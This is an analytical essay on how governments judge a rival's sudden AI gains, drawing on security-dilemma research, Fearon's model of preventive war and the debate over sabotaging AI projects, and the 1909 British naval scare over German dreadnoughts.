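Herz hoped that adversaries could learn to understand each other's fear. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested that hope with parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They found evidence in both countries, especially among the Chinese respondents, that ordinary people reason in the way the security dilemma requires, with each side acting out of defensive motives and failing to realise how the other sees it.

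They also tested perspective-taking, or considering a situation from the other side's point of view. It significantly changed people's policy preferences, often towards escalation. According to a University of Hong Kong page on the research, it can backfire when people perceive a threat to their own identity or goals. The effect also depends on what people already believe about the other country, which makes sense if they use those beliefs to imagine the rival's thoughts. Someone who already thinks Chinese leaders want to dominate Asia can become more worried after imagining their point of view. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on American and Chinese patterns of judgement, also cautions against treating perspective-taking and empathy as simple remedies for misperception.

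Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive arms, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the four did much to reduce people's sense of threat. But a questionnaire prompt is a weak treatment, and people who do not relax when reminded that defensive weapons exist might still relax if the other country scrapped its offensive ones.

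Members of the public do not decide how to respond to a foreign AI programme, and they answer surveys without secret reports, staff to question their judgement or responsibility for being wrong. Their answers are still some guide to how officials think. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared the results of 162 pairs of experimental treatments tested on both political elites and the public. He found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the gaps in their political attitudes arose because elites are a different mix of people, and had little to do with expertise. It would therefore be surprising if officials were free of the biases found in the surveys. However, the comparison covers many kinds of decision and does not show how strong any one bias is among the people who assess foreign AI.

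In *The Damocles Delusion*, the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy analysed all the available Cold War documents in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official record of American diplomacy. When officials had a greater sense of American power, they saw more threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. Language associated with intuitive thinking accounted for the link. In Pomeroy's experiments, people likewise perceived more threat when their country's power was rising than when it was falling. Text analysis cannot rule out every other cause, but the result gives reason to doubt that a country with a comfortable lead in AI will react more calmly when a rival catches up.

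Officials also have careers to think about. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about their views on China. The professionals disagreed more than talk of a rigid Washington consensus suggests, but many perceived some "hawkflation" or "groupthink" in the debate. If analysts play down their doubts to match the prevailing view, their superiors will hear fewer innocent explanations than the analysts have thought of.

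### Who in a government does the reading

The phrase "Washington thinks" itself makes a government look more unified than it is. A president and an intelligence agency can pay attention to different things about the same rival. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines what each relies on when judging an adversary's long-term political intentions. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former decision-makers and intelligence officials.

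She compared three theses. According to the capabilities thesis, observers infer intentions from changes in the rival's military power. A build-up is costly and makes war more feasible, so they treat it as a sign of hostility and treat cuts as a sign of peaceful aims. According to the behaviour thesis, observers look at costly acts of other kinds, such as invading a weak country, withdrawing from one, or signing a binding arms control treaty. Both theses assume fairly rational observers, and neither gives a reason to expect leaders and their agencies to rely on different evidence.

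Keren Yarhi-Milo's selective attention thesis holds that leaders rely on their own theories of what an adversary's behaviour means, and on vivid information, especially impressions from personal meetings. They pay less attention to abstract material, such as a table of missile numbers, however reliable it is. A leader who was already suspicious tends to explain away even costly gestures of goodwill. Intelligence agencies spend most of their resources collecting and analysing data about the adversary's forces, which they can track year after year. They must also assess intentions, and because there is no straightforward method for this, they have a strong incentive to use their expertise on military forces.

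Yarhi-Milo tested the theses on three cases that differ in what the adversary was doing.

| Observers | Change in the adversary's forces | The adversary's other conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Carter administration, 1977–80 | Moderate Soviet build-up from rough parity | Signed the SALT II arms treaty; intervened in Ethiopia; invaded Afghanistan |
| Reagan's second administration | Moderate Soviet reduction from rough parity | Gorbachev took a series of extremely costly steps |
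| Britain before the Second World War | Unprecedented German build-up from great inferiority to advantage | Took over Czechoslovakia |

The British case should have favoured the capabilities thesis, because German forces grew so dramatically that the growth was hard to ignore. The end of the Cold War should have favoured the behaviour thesis, because few leaders have given up as much as Gorbachev did. Yarhi-Milo checked whether views of the adversary changed when each thesis predicted they would, and whether leaders and agencies cited the relevant evidence when explaining their views. Across the three cases, the selective attention thesis fitted the record better than the other two. Agencies relied on military inventories, and leaders on their own theories and personal impressions.

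Chamberlain is the best-known example of a leader relying on a personal impression. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word. By then, the British had years of figures on German rearmament.

In the Carter case, the agencies' attention to Soviet weapons fits the capabilities thesis as well as Yarhi-Milo's own, so the case cannot show whether analysts counted weapons because weapons are informative or because they knew how to count them. All three of her cases concern Western democracies assessing dictatorships, because the dictatorships' archives are too thin. The cases therefore help little in predicting how Chinese leaders and agencies divide the work of assessing an adversary. Yarhi-Milo also did not ask whose assessments were right, so her study does not establish how often a leader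 who trusts a personal impression over a missile count is mistaken.

### When the agency reports a jump and the leader has already decided

Suppose an American intelligence agency reports that a Chinese model has made a year's progress in a few weeks. If the agency behaves like those Yarhi-Milo studied, its report will be strongest on what analysts can count, such as test scores, chips and data centres. Its judgement of Chinese intentions will probably rely on those numbers, even though they don't measure intentions.

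The report then reaches the president. One president might put the chance that China is aggressive at 50 per cent, and another might put it at 10. If both accept that a jump is twice as likely from an aggressive rival, the first moves to 67 per cent and the second to 18. They still disagree, but neither is biased, because they started with different estimates and gave the report the same weight. But if the suspicious president can think of no innocent cause, he may treat the jump as six times as likely from an aggressive rival, while the trusting one may decide that it is only commercial and no evidence of intent either way. Their estimates then become 86 per cent and 10 per cent, and the report's contents had little to do with either result.

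A second report explaining that the gain probably came from a better training method or stolen weights might not help much, because it would be technical and abstract, the kind of evidence that Yarhi-Milo expects leaders to neglect. A meeting with the Chinese leader would be more vivid, but it could mislead. He might lie convincingly, or he might truthfully deny that any crash programme exists and still sound evasive, especially if people he has never heard of stole the weights.

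*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found a similar pattern among members of the Israeli parliament. They differed significantly in how credible they found costly signals, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy more than their military or political experience. A president with long experience in government may therefore be as attached to his view of China as one with none.

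Advisers could correct a leader's suspicion, but they could also deepen it. Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub (2024) examined 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Conflictual choices became more likely as hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own disposition. In a group experiment, Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new information. Resolve, the willingness to stand firm, is different from hostility, but the pattern is worrying for a committee that starts its meeting with the test score and hears about the possible theft at the end.

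Sometimes one part of the government knows the innocent explanation, but the analyst who needs it does not. Roger Hilsman, a State Department official under Kennedy, pointed out that people who knew about secret American reconnaissance flights over the Soviet Union could make better sense of some Soviet statements than colleagues who did not. Before Pearl Harbor, Washington warned the army commander in Hawaii, General Short, to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short was worried about local saboteurs and thought it meant sabotage. In the AI case, an investigator who knows that intruders reached an American company's servers may have no reason to talk to the analyst who tracks Chinese AI test scores. If the company itself has not noticed the theft, no one the analyst could ask knows about it.

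### How much bias adds

Jervis thought leaders had more often wrongly believed that others planned to act against them than been lulled by a future aggressor. Some officials see it as their job to suspect everyone, and treating a doubtful state as hostile feels safer. His comparison was an impression from historical cases, not a count, which would be difficult because someone would first have to establish what each supposed aggressor really wanted. The experiments show that particular biases exist and that groups do not remove them, but they do not measure how much bias adds to a government's estimate of a rival's hostility.

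A biased estimate may lead to the same decision as an unbiased one. Jervis pointed out that officials who overestimate hostility would not necessarily do better by correcting themselves, because mistaking an enemy for a friend may do more harm than the reverse. If failing to prepare for an aggressive rival would do three times as much harm as a needless arms race with a peaceful one, preparing is the better choice whenever the chance of aggression is above 25 per cent. The analyst from the worked example started at 20 per cent, and the jump raised her estimate to 33 per cent by sound reasoning, which was enough to justify preparing. If she had forgotten that a peaceful rival could also make such a jump through luck or theft, she would have reached 60 per cent and given the same advice. Had the two mistakes been equally harmful, the threshold would have been 50 per cent, and only the biased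 estimate would have exceeded it.

Jervis suggested several safeguards, all of which take time and cause arguments. Officials can write down in advance what would count for and against their view of a rival, so that they know when to be surprised. Before it sees a sudden AI gain, an agency could record how often it expects a peaceful developer to make one. Governments can also appoint people to argue for an unpopular theory, preferably people who believe it. In 1962, ships with unusually large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, so their cargo was bulky but light. Jervis thought that only someone trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to work out that the cargo had to be missiles. Someone trying to prove theft might likewise look closely at whether a Chinese model makes the same odd mistakes as an American one.

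Such safeguards may matter most after the government has reacted, because a biased estimate is harder to reverse. If the threshold for action is a 25 per cent chance that the rival is aggressive, the analyst whose estimate is 33 per cent needs evidence just over 1.5 times as likely from a peaceful rival as from an aggressive one before she would advise standing down. If her estimate is 60 per cent, she needs evidence more than 4.5 times as likely.

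## Why a fast shift in power can prompt an attack

Suppose the analyst in the earlier examples learns for certain, from a well-placed spy, that her rival is a security seeker with no plan to attack anyone. Her government could still have a rational motive for war if the rival's power is about to rise quickly.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments go to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why they may not reach one. The first is private information, since each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. The second is the commitment problem. A rising state, for example, cannot guarantee now that it won't exploit its greater power later, so a rival may launch a preventive attack to stop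 it from becoming stronger. This can happen even between governments that understand each other perfectly.

### Sharing a fishery with a rising neighbour

Suppose that the two neighbours on the river share a fishery worth 1 in every period. In each period the eastern government demands a share, and the western government either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole fishery for good. Fighting lowers the west's payoff by *c*, once. Both governments value each period at a fraction δ of the one before. The eastern country is growing stronger, so its chance of winning a war is *p*₁ now and a higher *p*₂ from the next period on.

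Once the east is stronger, it will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. In Fearon's model that is a share of *p*₂ + *c*(1 − δ), which leaves the west with exactly what a war would then be worth to it. The east may want to offer something better, but nobody could hold it to the promise. It can compensate the west only in the present, and the most it can give up is the whole fishery for one period. The west is therefore choosing between

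attacking now: (1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − δ) − *c*

accepting: 1 + δ × [(1 − *p*₂) ÷ (1 − δ) − *c*]

and it does better to attack whenever

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.8, *c* is 1, and east and west start level, with *p*₁ at 0.5. (If a period lasts five years, a δ of 0.8 means valuing each year about 4 per cent less than the last.) If the east's chance of winning is about to jump to 0.7, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.04, so the west attacks. If the same rise takes two periods, reaching 0.6 after the first, the left side is −0.02 at the first step and −0.04 at the second, so the west stays at peace.

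| East's chance of winning | Most the west can expect to receive in periods 1, 2, and 3 onwards | Value of peace to the west | Value of attacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.7 | 100%, 10%, 10% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.7 | 100%, 60%, 10% | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The west ends up with a tenth of the fish whether the east rises quickly or slowly. The slower rise makes waiting worthwhile for the west because it adds a period in which the east is still too weak to avoid sharing. Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, worth 2.5 to each, to war. The east cannot credibly offer one, because from the second period it could take 90 per cent.

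With these numbers, the west would tolerate a rise of at most 17.5 points in one period. This limit depends heavily on patience. If δ were 0.95, the limit in the first period would be about 3 points, and even the two smaller steps would provoke an attack. A more patient government gives more weight to a permanent loss and less to a single good year or the one-off cost of a war.

### Fear of the later peace

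Fearon stressed that a declining state like the west in this example fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than an invasion. He interpreted the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, even if it had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, but control of that much oil would have given Iraq a great deal of leverage. One could predict higher oil prices without knowing anything about Saddam Hussein's intentions.

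German leaders before 1914 had a similar worry about Russia, whose army was growing. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany, but it could have pressed harder in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders thought would endanger Austria-Hungary's stability. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack, but Fearon argued that the promise would have been worthless because a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a more assertive policy whatever its overall aims. He did not claim that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the July crisis that Russia would back down, but their fear of its future strength made them more willing to risk that it would not.

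Fearon also argues that a rising state has a reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, if it can, because doing so may prevent an attack. He saw this in the old European practice of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals to gain some too. But such a concession can create the same problem in reverse, by strengthening a rival that may then demand more. In 1939 the Finns refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because they did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed.

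### How large a shift is too large

Fearon treated preventive war, first-strike advantages and disputes over strategic territory as separate commitment problems. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that all three share one mechanism. Avoiding war preserves a surplus equal to whatever the war would destroy. If power shifts by more than that surplus in one period, the rising side cannot offer enough to prevent a war. A first-strike advantage creates such a shift because a government that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Territory creates one when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly makes the next war much easier to win. If each concession changes the odds only slightly, the weaker side gives ground step by step and no war occurs.

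Powell also objected that, in Fearon's arithmetic, even a small shift in power can set off a war between very patient states, as in the example with the patient government. This happens because *c* is a fixed sum, which is tiny to such states compared with everything at stake. He thought it more natural to assume that war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the good. Two very patient states then fight over a one-time shift in the odds only if it is larger than *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). If war would destroy a tenth of the good, the shift has to exceed about 11 percentage points, and if it would destroy a fifth, 25 points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

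That makes the theory less alarming for countries with nuclear weapons than its reputation suggests. The theory also leaves much unexplained in other cases. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

Powell also gives reasons to doubt that better information will calm a rivalry. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions partly to find out. War became more likely as British leaders learned that he wanted more than they were willing to give. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote days before the war that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, he could see no way of accommodating him. A state may also attack when it expects no shift in power, if paying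 indefinitely for the forces that deter its rival would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. A government that saw no end to an expensive AI race could reason the same way.

### Attacking on a guess

In Fearon's model the west sees the rise coming and knows its size. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped this assumption in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They pointed out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals could see the investment, the threat of a preventive war would deter the state from making it. If they can't see it, the state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal its new strength once it is in place. Rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence, and they will sometimes attack a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro's example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

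The fishery example shows how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose the neighbours split the catch evenly and will keep doing so unless the east makes its jump to 0.7. Peace is worth 2.5 to the west if no jump comes and 0.9 if one does, while attacking is worth 1.5, so the west should attack once it thinks a jump is more than 62.5 per cent likely. If the west lost 0.5 by attacking instead of 1, the threshold would drop to about 42 per cent, and more than half of the attacks made at that threshold would hit a neighbour that was not about to jump. Debs and Monteiro similarly concluded that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely governments are to launch it against states that are not arming.

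A preventive attack makes sense only before the rival's power has risen, because afterwards the declining state has lost the better odds that made fighting attractive. A sudden AI gain therefore gives a government a preventive motive mainly by changing what officials expect to happen next, and that depends heavily on what they think caused the gain. Suppose a theft of model weights has raised the rival's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.5. (A real theft might raise it much less.) If officials know about the theft and expect the rival's chance to stay at 0.5, the left side of Fearon's condition is −0.1 and they have no preventive reason to attack. If they mistake the theft for a crash programme and expect the chance to reach 0.7 in the next period, the left side is 0.06 and they attack. The rival might also use the stolen model to speed up its own research and make further gains, so learning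 of the theft would reduce officials' fear without removing it.

A hidden gain in strength can also lead the side that made it to attack. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its untested army had improved. It was willing to compromise, but it could not convince the Russians of its strength, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. Russia offered too little, and Japan attacked. Similarly, a government with a much better AI model than its rival suspects might demand more than the rival thinks is justified, and be unable to show why without revealing what the model can do.

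### Sabotage as a way to stop an AI breakout

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI treats the threat of preventive attack as a source of stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state in sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field, might overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. It argues that rivals would therefore disable the project first, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres and power supplies, and that no state would dare to make the attempt knowing this. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

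Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the argument into premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Delaney considers the case in which the United States leads and China must decide whether to interfere.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
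| If so, China delays the American effort by at least six months through sabotage or attack | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

He treats these probabilities as largely independent and multiplies them to get roughly 25 per cent. The numbers are one researcher's judgement, and he notes that the third affects the second, since Chinese leaders will be slower to attack if they expect fierce retaliation. The rest of his essay explains what might change these estimates.

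Delaney's first premise rests on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. AI that automates AI research might turn a small lead into a huge one, but nuclear weapons would be hard to neutralise even then. He finds the second premise plausible because promises the United States made beforehand would probably not bind it afterwards, which is Fearon's commitment problem. But he notes that China may prefer to catch up by copying, and may steal model weights well into the period of fastest progress. A country that expects to follow quickly has less reason to attack. There is also no clear line at which an AI project becomes intolerable, so a leader could advance gradually without giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

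A preventive attack could be less likely if AI progress were very slow or very fast. Delaney thinks that if progress were too slow, the leader might never gain a decisive advantage, and if it were too fast, China might notice too late. A large algorithmic breakthrough could catch Chinese leaders off guard, though he thinks this would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady so far. He expects a rise over months or years to be slow enough to notice, but it would still be far too fast for the kind of compensation that kept the peace in the fishery. Preventive attack is therefore most worrying when rivals can see a rise coming and cannot be compensated for accepting it.

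In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) used the same logic to argue against a US race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argued that this would require an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in capability, because otherwise other states would keep up. But if the leap is that large and rivals understand it, they have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before it happens. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not detect the project, or thought they might win the race themselves.

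Rivals' beliefs therefore matter as much as the technology. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that shape the pressure for such an attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from their research in *Import AI 430* (2025) that whether the race makes war more likely depends on whether people believe in powerful AI. An expert who convinces a government that it is coming may therefore also make an attack more tempting. Clark still called it an obvious first reaction that keeping officials uninformed would be crazy.

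In August 2026, Stokes wrote in a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese system with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. He included preventive strikes before China had built it. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the idea as widely criticised as reckless. Yet the CNAS report also holds that building AGI would not automatically make a state geopolitically dominant, because the state would have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and sometimes that would not work.

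### Whether an AI gain changes who would win

Fearon's condition concerns the odds of winning a war, and a test score is only indirectly related to those odds. Fearon doubts that AI will change them much between nuclear powers. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state with a huge AI-driven advantage on the battlefield could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of its cities. The weaker side has many ways to keep that ability, such as cutting its nuclear command systems off from outside networks or, if missile defences became very good, smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory. A disarming first strike would need an enormous number of things to go right at once, and nobody could test it beforehand. He concludes that reaching AGI first is unlikely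 to bring a sudden military leap that would justify panic or preventive attack today.

By Powell's reasoning, nuclear weapons weaken the case for open war because they keep the odds of victory from shifting far and make fighting ruinous. They weaken the case for sabotage much less. A cyberattack on a training run might do the attacker little harm and draw no nuclear reply, and governments can talk themselves into a low-risk attack on thin evidence more easily than a dangerous one.

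Other contributors to the same collection disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states misjudge one another, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks haste is the problem. The fishery example supports Brundage's worry about speed, since the west attacks there without any ambiguity, while the section on guessing supports Kreps's worry about misjudgment. But her remedy requires transparency as well as speed, and competition tends to make governments and companies more secretive.

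In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND disputes the assumption that power would shift suddenly. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with some fields moving well ahead of others. Many gains would also take years to become useful, because someone has to validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. If so, no single moment would give one side complete superiority, and there would be little to gain by attacking at any particular time. Test scores could still jump even if power shifts gradually.

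Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier criticised mutual assured AI malfunction as a policy, doubting that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but a few nearby buildings are far easier to hit than an industry spread across a continent. Mazarr and his colleagues also doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, and feared that both sides would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Delaney argues that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. Russia does not know exactly which flight over NATO territory would get one of its aircraft shot down, and this uncertainty still makes it more careful. The comparison works less well for AI, because both sides can see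 a Russian jet but cannot see what a training run is for.

The prediction of gradual progress could be wrong, and Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. Even if progress is gradual, leaders who expect a sudden breakthrough might act in destabilising ways. He thinks neither government reasons like this so far. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

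His alternative relies on mutual assurances and above all on resilience, including hidden, dispersed and hardened AI facilities, so that an attacker could not expect to get away with a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend a more resilient AI industry, without trying to slow progress. Governments demand better evidence when an attack would cost them more. In the fishery, doubling the cost moved the limit from 42 to 62.5 per cent. But a hardened data centre also protects a country that means to race ahead and ignore its rivals' threats. Delaney lists hardening among the steps for people who want the United States to race, and suggests that supporters of mutual sabotage should want data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. A foreign government could not easily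 tell whether the owners of a new underground data centre feared an attack or planned to race ahead despite threats.

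## Two past cases: German battleships in 1909 and Chinese missile silos in 2021

Governments were guessing at the purpose of other countries' construction long before data centres existed. In 1909 British officials came to believe that Germany was secretly speeding up its battleship programme, but it was not. In 2021 satellite images showed hundreds of new missile silos in China, and the commander of American nuclear forces spoke of a breakout. People still disagree about what the silos are for.

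### Early orders in Danzig and Hamburg

HMS *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy completed in 1906, made every earlier battleship obsolete, so Britain lost much of its lead at sea and Germany had a chance to catch up. According to Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, Germany's 1908 navy law scheduled four dreadnoughts a year until 1911, then two a year until 1917. (The figures include battlecruisers, which were faster ships of similar size.) The British government instead asked Parliament for ships one year at a time, and for 1908 it asked for two.

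Germany's battleship-building timetable was public, so the British could work out when each ship should be ready. In late 1908 they learned that German yards were starting work ahead of schedule. Some historians have attributed the scare that followed to rumour or to admirals who wanted a bigger budget. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, examined the reports that reached the Admiralty, which ran the navy, and found that the evidence was real and that senior officials believed it.

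The Admiralty had watched German industry for years. Heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than a dreadnought's hull. Germany's came mainly from the Krupp works at Essen, which grew by about five acres a year between 1903 and 1908. British naval attachés in Berlin toured the works and saw new construction everywhere. By July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, believed Germany would be able to begin building eight or nine battleships a year. The Admiralty had recently put Britain's limit at six.

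Even so, nobody panicked, because a government that can build more ships may not intend to. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, later told Parliament that the Admiralty knew all about Krupp's expansion in the winter of 1907–08 and had no indication that Germany meant to build early (Hansard, 1909).

In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that shipyards had received orders for two battleships that were not due until the following April. The new attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and added that the yards were collecting materials. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him visit. It also turned away Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers and gathered intelligence for the Admiralty. In February 1909 Dawson walked out onto the ice in front of the yard and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship.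 He also reported on Krupp's purchases of nickel, a metal used in guns and armour. Krupp was buying as much for half a year as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

Dawson and Heath were right that the yards had started early. The Admiralty then inferred that the ships would also be finished early, and that Germany might do the same with the next year's ships.

| Estimate | German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 |
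|---|---|
| Published timetable, as the British read it | 13 |
| Admiralty forecast if Germany was building ahead | 17 |
| Highest number the Admiralty thought possible | 21 |
| Actual number | 10 |

Britain expected to have 18 ships. Germany's yearly programme was four ships, so a German total of 17 meant it was a year ahead of the schedule in its own law, and 21 meant it was two years ahead.

The forecast overestimated how fast Germany could build battleships. Slade thought it could finish one in little more than two years, but in 1909 German yards needed 36 to 40 months. Almost all the armour came from a single combine, which usually delivered late, and the German naval office caused further delays with hasty design changes and late inspections. Visitors to Essen could see the workshops but not the late deliveries of armour. Seligmann found little sign in the surviving British papers that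 anyone had allowed for these delays.

### An explanation that was true and that few believed

The Admiralty had probably heard the innocent explanation before the alarm began. Philip Dumas, Heath's predecessor, returned to London in August 1908. He later claimed to have told Admiral Fisher, the professional head of the navy, that the Germans were starting ships early to keep their yards busy during a slump. People often improve such claims in hindsight, but ten days after their meeting Fisher wrote to McKenna about a report that the Germans would lay down an extra dreadnought because their dockyards were short of work. By winter Fisher was fighting the cabinet for more ships.

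Admiral von Tirpitz, who had designed the German programme, gave the Reichstag a similar explanation in March 1909. He said he had promised the two contracts early to get a better price. The yards would receive no money until the Reichstag voted it, and if Schichau had begun work early to avoid dismissing its workmen, that was its own decision. He expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909.

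On 29 March 1909, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the House of Commons that Germany had given assurances that it would not speed up its programme and would not have thirteen dreadnoughts until the end of 1912 (Hansard, 1909). Grey accepted this as sincere, but he pointed out that it was a spoken declaration of intention and left the German government free to change its mind. According to Sondhaus's list of completion dates, Germany finished its thirteenth ship in August 1912, only a few months earlier than it had said.

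Many people in London did not believe it. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of the published schedule, and the Admiralty had just caught him doing it. Fisher told an official at court that "we must have a large margin against lying". Seligmann thinks the Admiralty was prudent rather than paranoid, and he is partly right. A man caught in one false denial would make the next whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence. Even perfectly rational officials, like the states in Kydd's model, would have become more suspicious. But the explanation about prices and jobs did not depend on Tirpitz's honesty, since Dumas had apparently reported from his own knowledge of Germany that the shipyards were short of work.

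The assurances also came late. Sondhaus thinks Tirpitz's public denial would have had more effect two months earlier. Tirpitz had chosen to say nothing until he saw how many ships the British government would request, and his detailed explanation reached London on 27 March, when Parliament was well into its debate.

### Eight ships

According to Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024), the cabinet disagreed about whether the reports were true and how to respond. McKenna and the admirals first asked for six dreadnoughts and then for eight. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who wanted the money for social programmes, would accept four. In February the cabinet agreed to build four, with another four to follow by April 1910 if German building made them necessary. The opposition campaigned under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait," and the government eventually settled on eight.

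Grey had argued in March that the urgent need was the capacity to build quickly. Britain already had more capacity than Germany for hulls and engines, and the Admiralty was arranging for manufacturers to enlarge their plant for gun mountings. With that capacity, the government could have waited for better information and still caught up if Britain turned out to be behind. Expanding capacity would probably also have alarmed the Germans less than ordering eight ships.

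In July the government asked for the other four ships anyway, and the Commons agreed by 280 votes to 98. McKenna now based his case partly on new Italian and Austrian programmes of four ships each. When an MP asked whether Germany had kept its word, McKenna replied, according to Hansard, that the "only possible explanation" for the ship begun early was that the German government wanted to complete it as soon as possible. Tirpitz had publicly given a different explanation four months earlier.

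In February 1911 McKenna accepted this explanation, telling the Commons that Germany had promised the contracts early "only for financial and labour reasons" (Hansard, 1911). The large first payments, which the Admiralty had taken as a sign of haste, had reflected more expensive ships. He also pointed out that he had corrected his forecast on 29 March 1909, thirteen days after making it. Five days after McKenna's statement, another MP asked why the government had gone on to build all eight ships if it had accepted the German figure of thirteen (Hansard, 1911). McKenna said the answer was too long for a reply to a parliamentary question.

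By Sondhaus's dates, Britain had fifteen dreadnoughts at the end of March 1912, and none of the four extra ships was ready. The alarm was wrong about when Britain needed more ships, but the rivalry was real, and Britain would still have had to respond to Germany at some point. Grey told the Commons that Germany's published naval law alone would eventually give it 33 dreadnoughts, the most powerful fleet the world had yet seen, whether it built them quickly or slowly.

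### Why nobody inspected the shipyards

On 10 March 1909 Grey suggested to the German ambassador that each country let the other's naval attachés inspect its dreadnoughts under construction. The Germans refused. According to Sondhaus, they did not mind revealing how many ships they were building, but Tirpitz wanted to keep the size and quality of his latest designs secret. Inspections to count the ships would also have let attachés judge how thick their armour was.

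In his speech on 29 March, Grey suggested a looser version in which the two admiralties would exchange figures on spending and progress. At the time, a German assurance went from the German Admiralty through the German Foreign Office, the ambassador and Grey to the British Admiralty. He did not think messages relayed this way would ever settle the doubts about the pace of building. He had also heard from travellers that Germans feared a British attack, which he called "a most wild apprehension", and he saw that every British debate about German ships fed that fear. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online also describes German fear of an imminent British strike and British suspicion of secret building.

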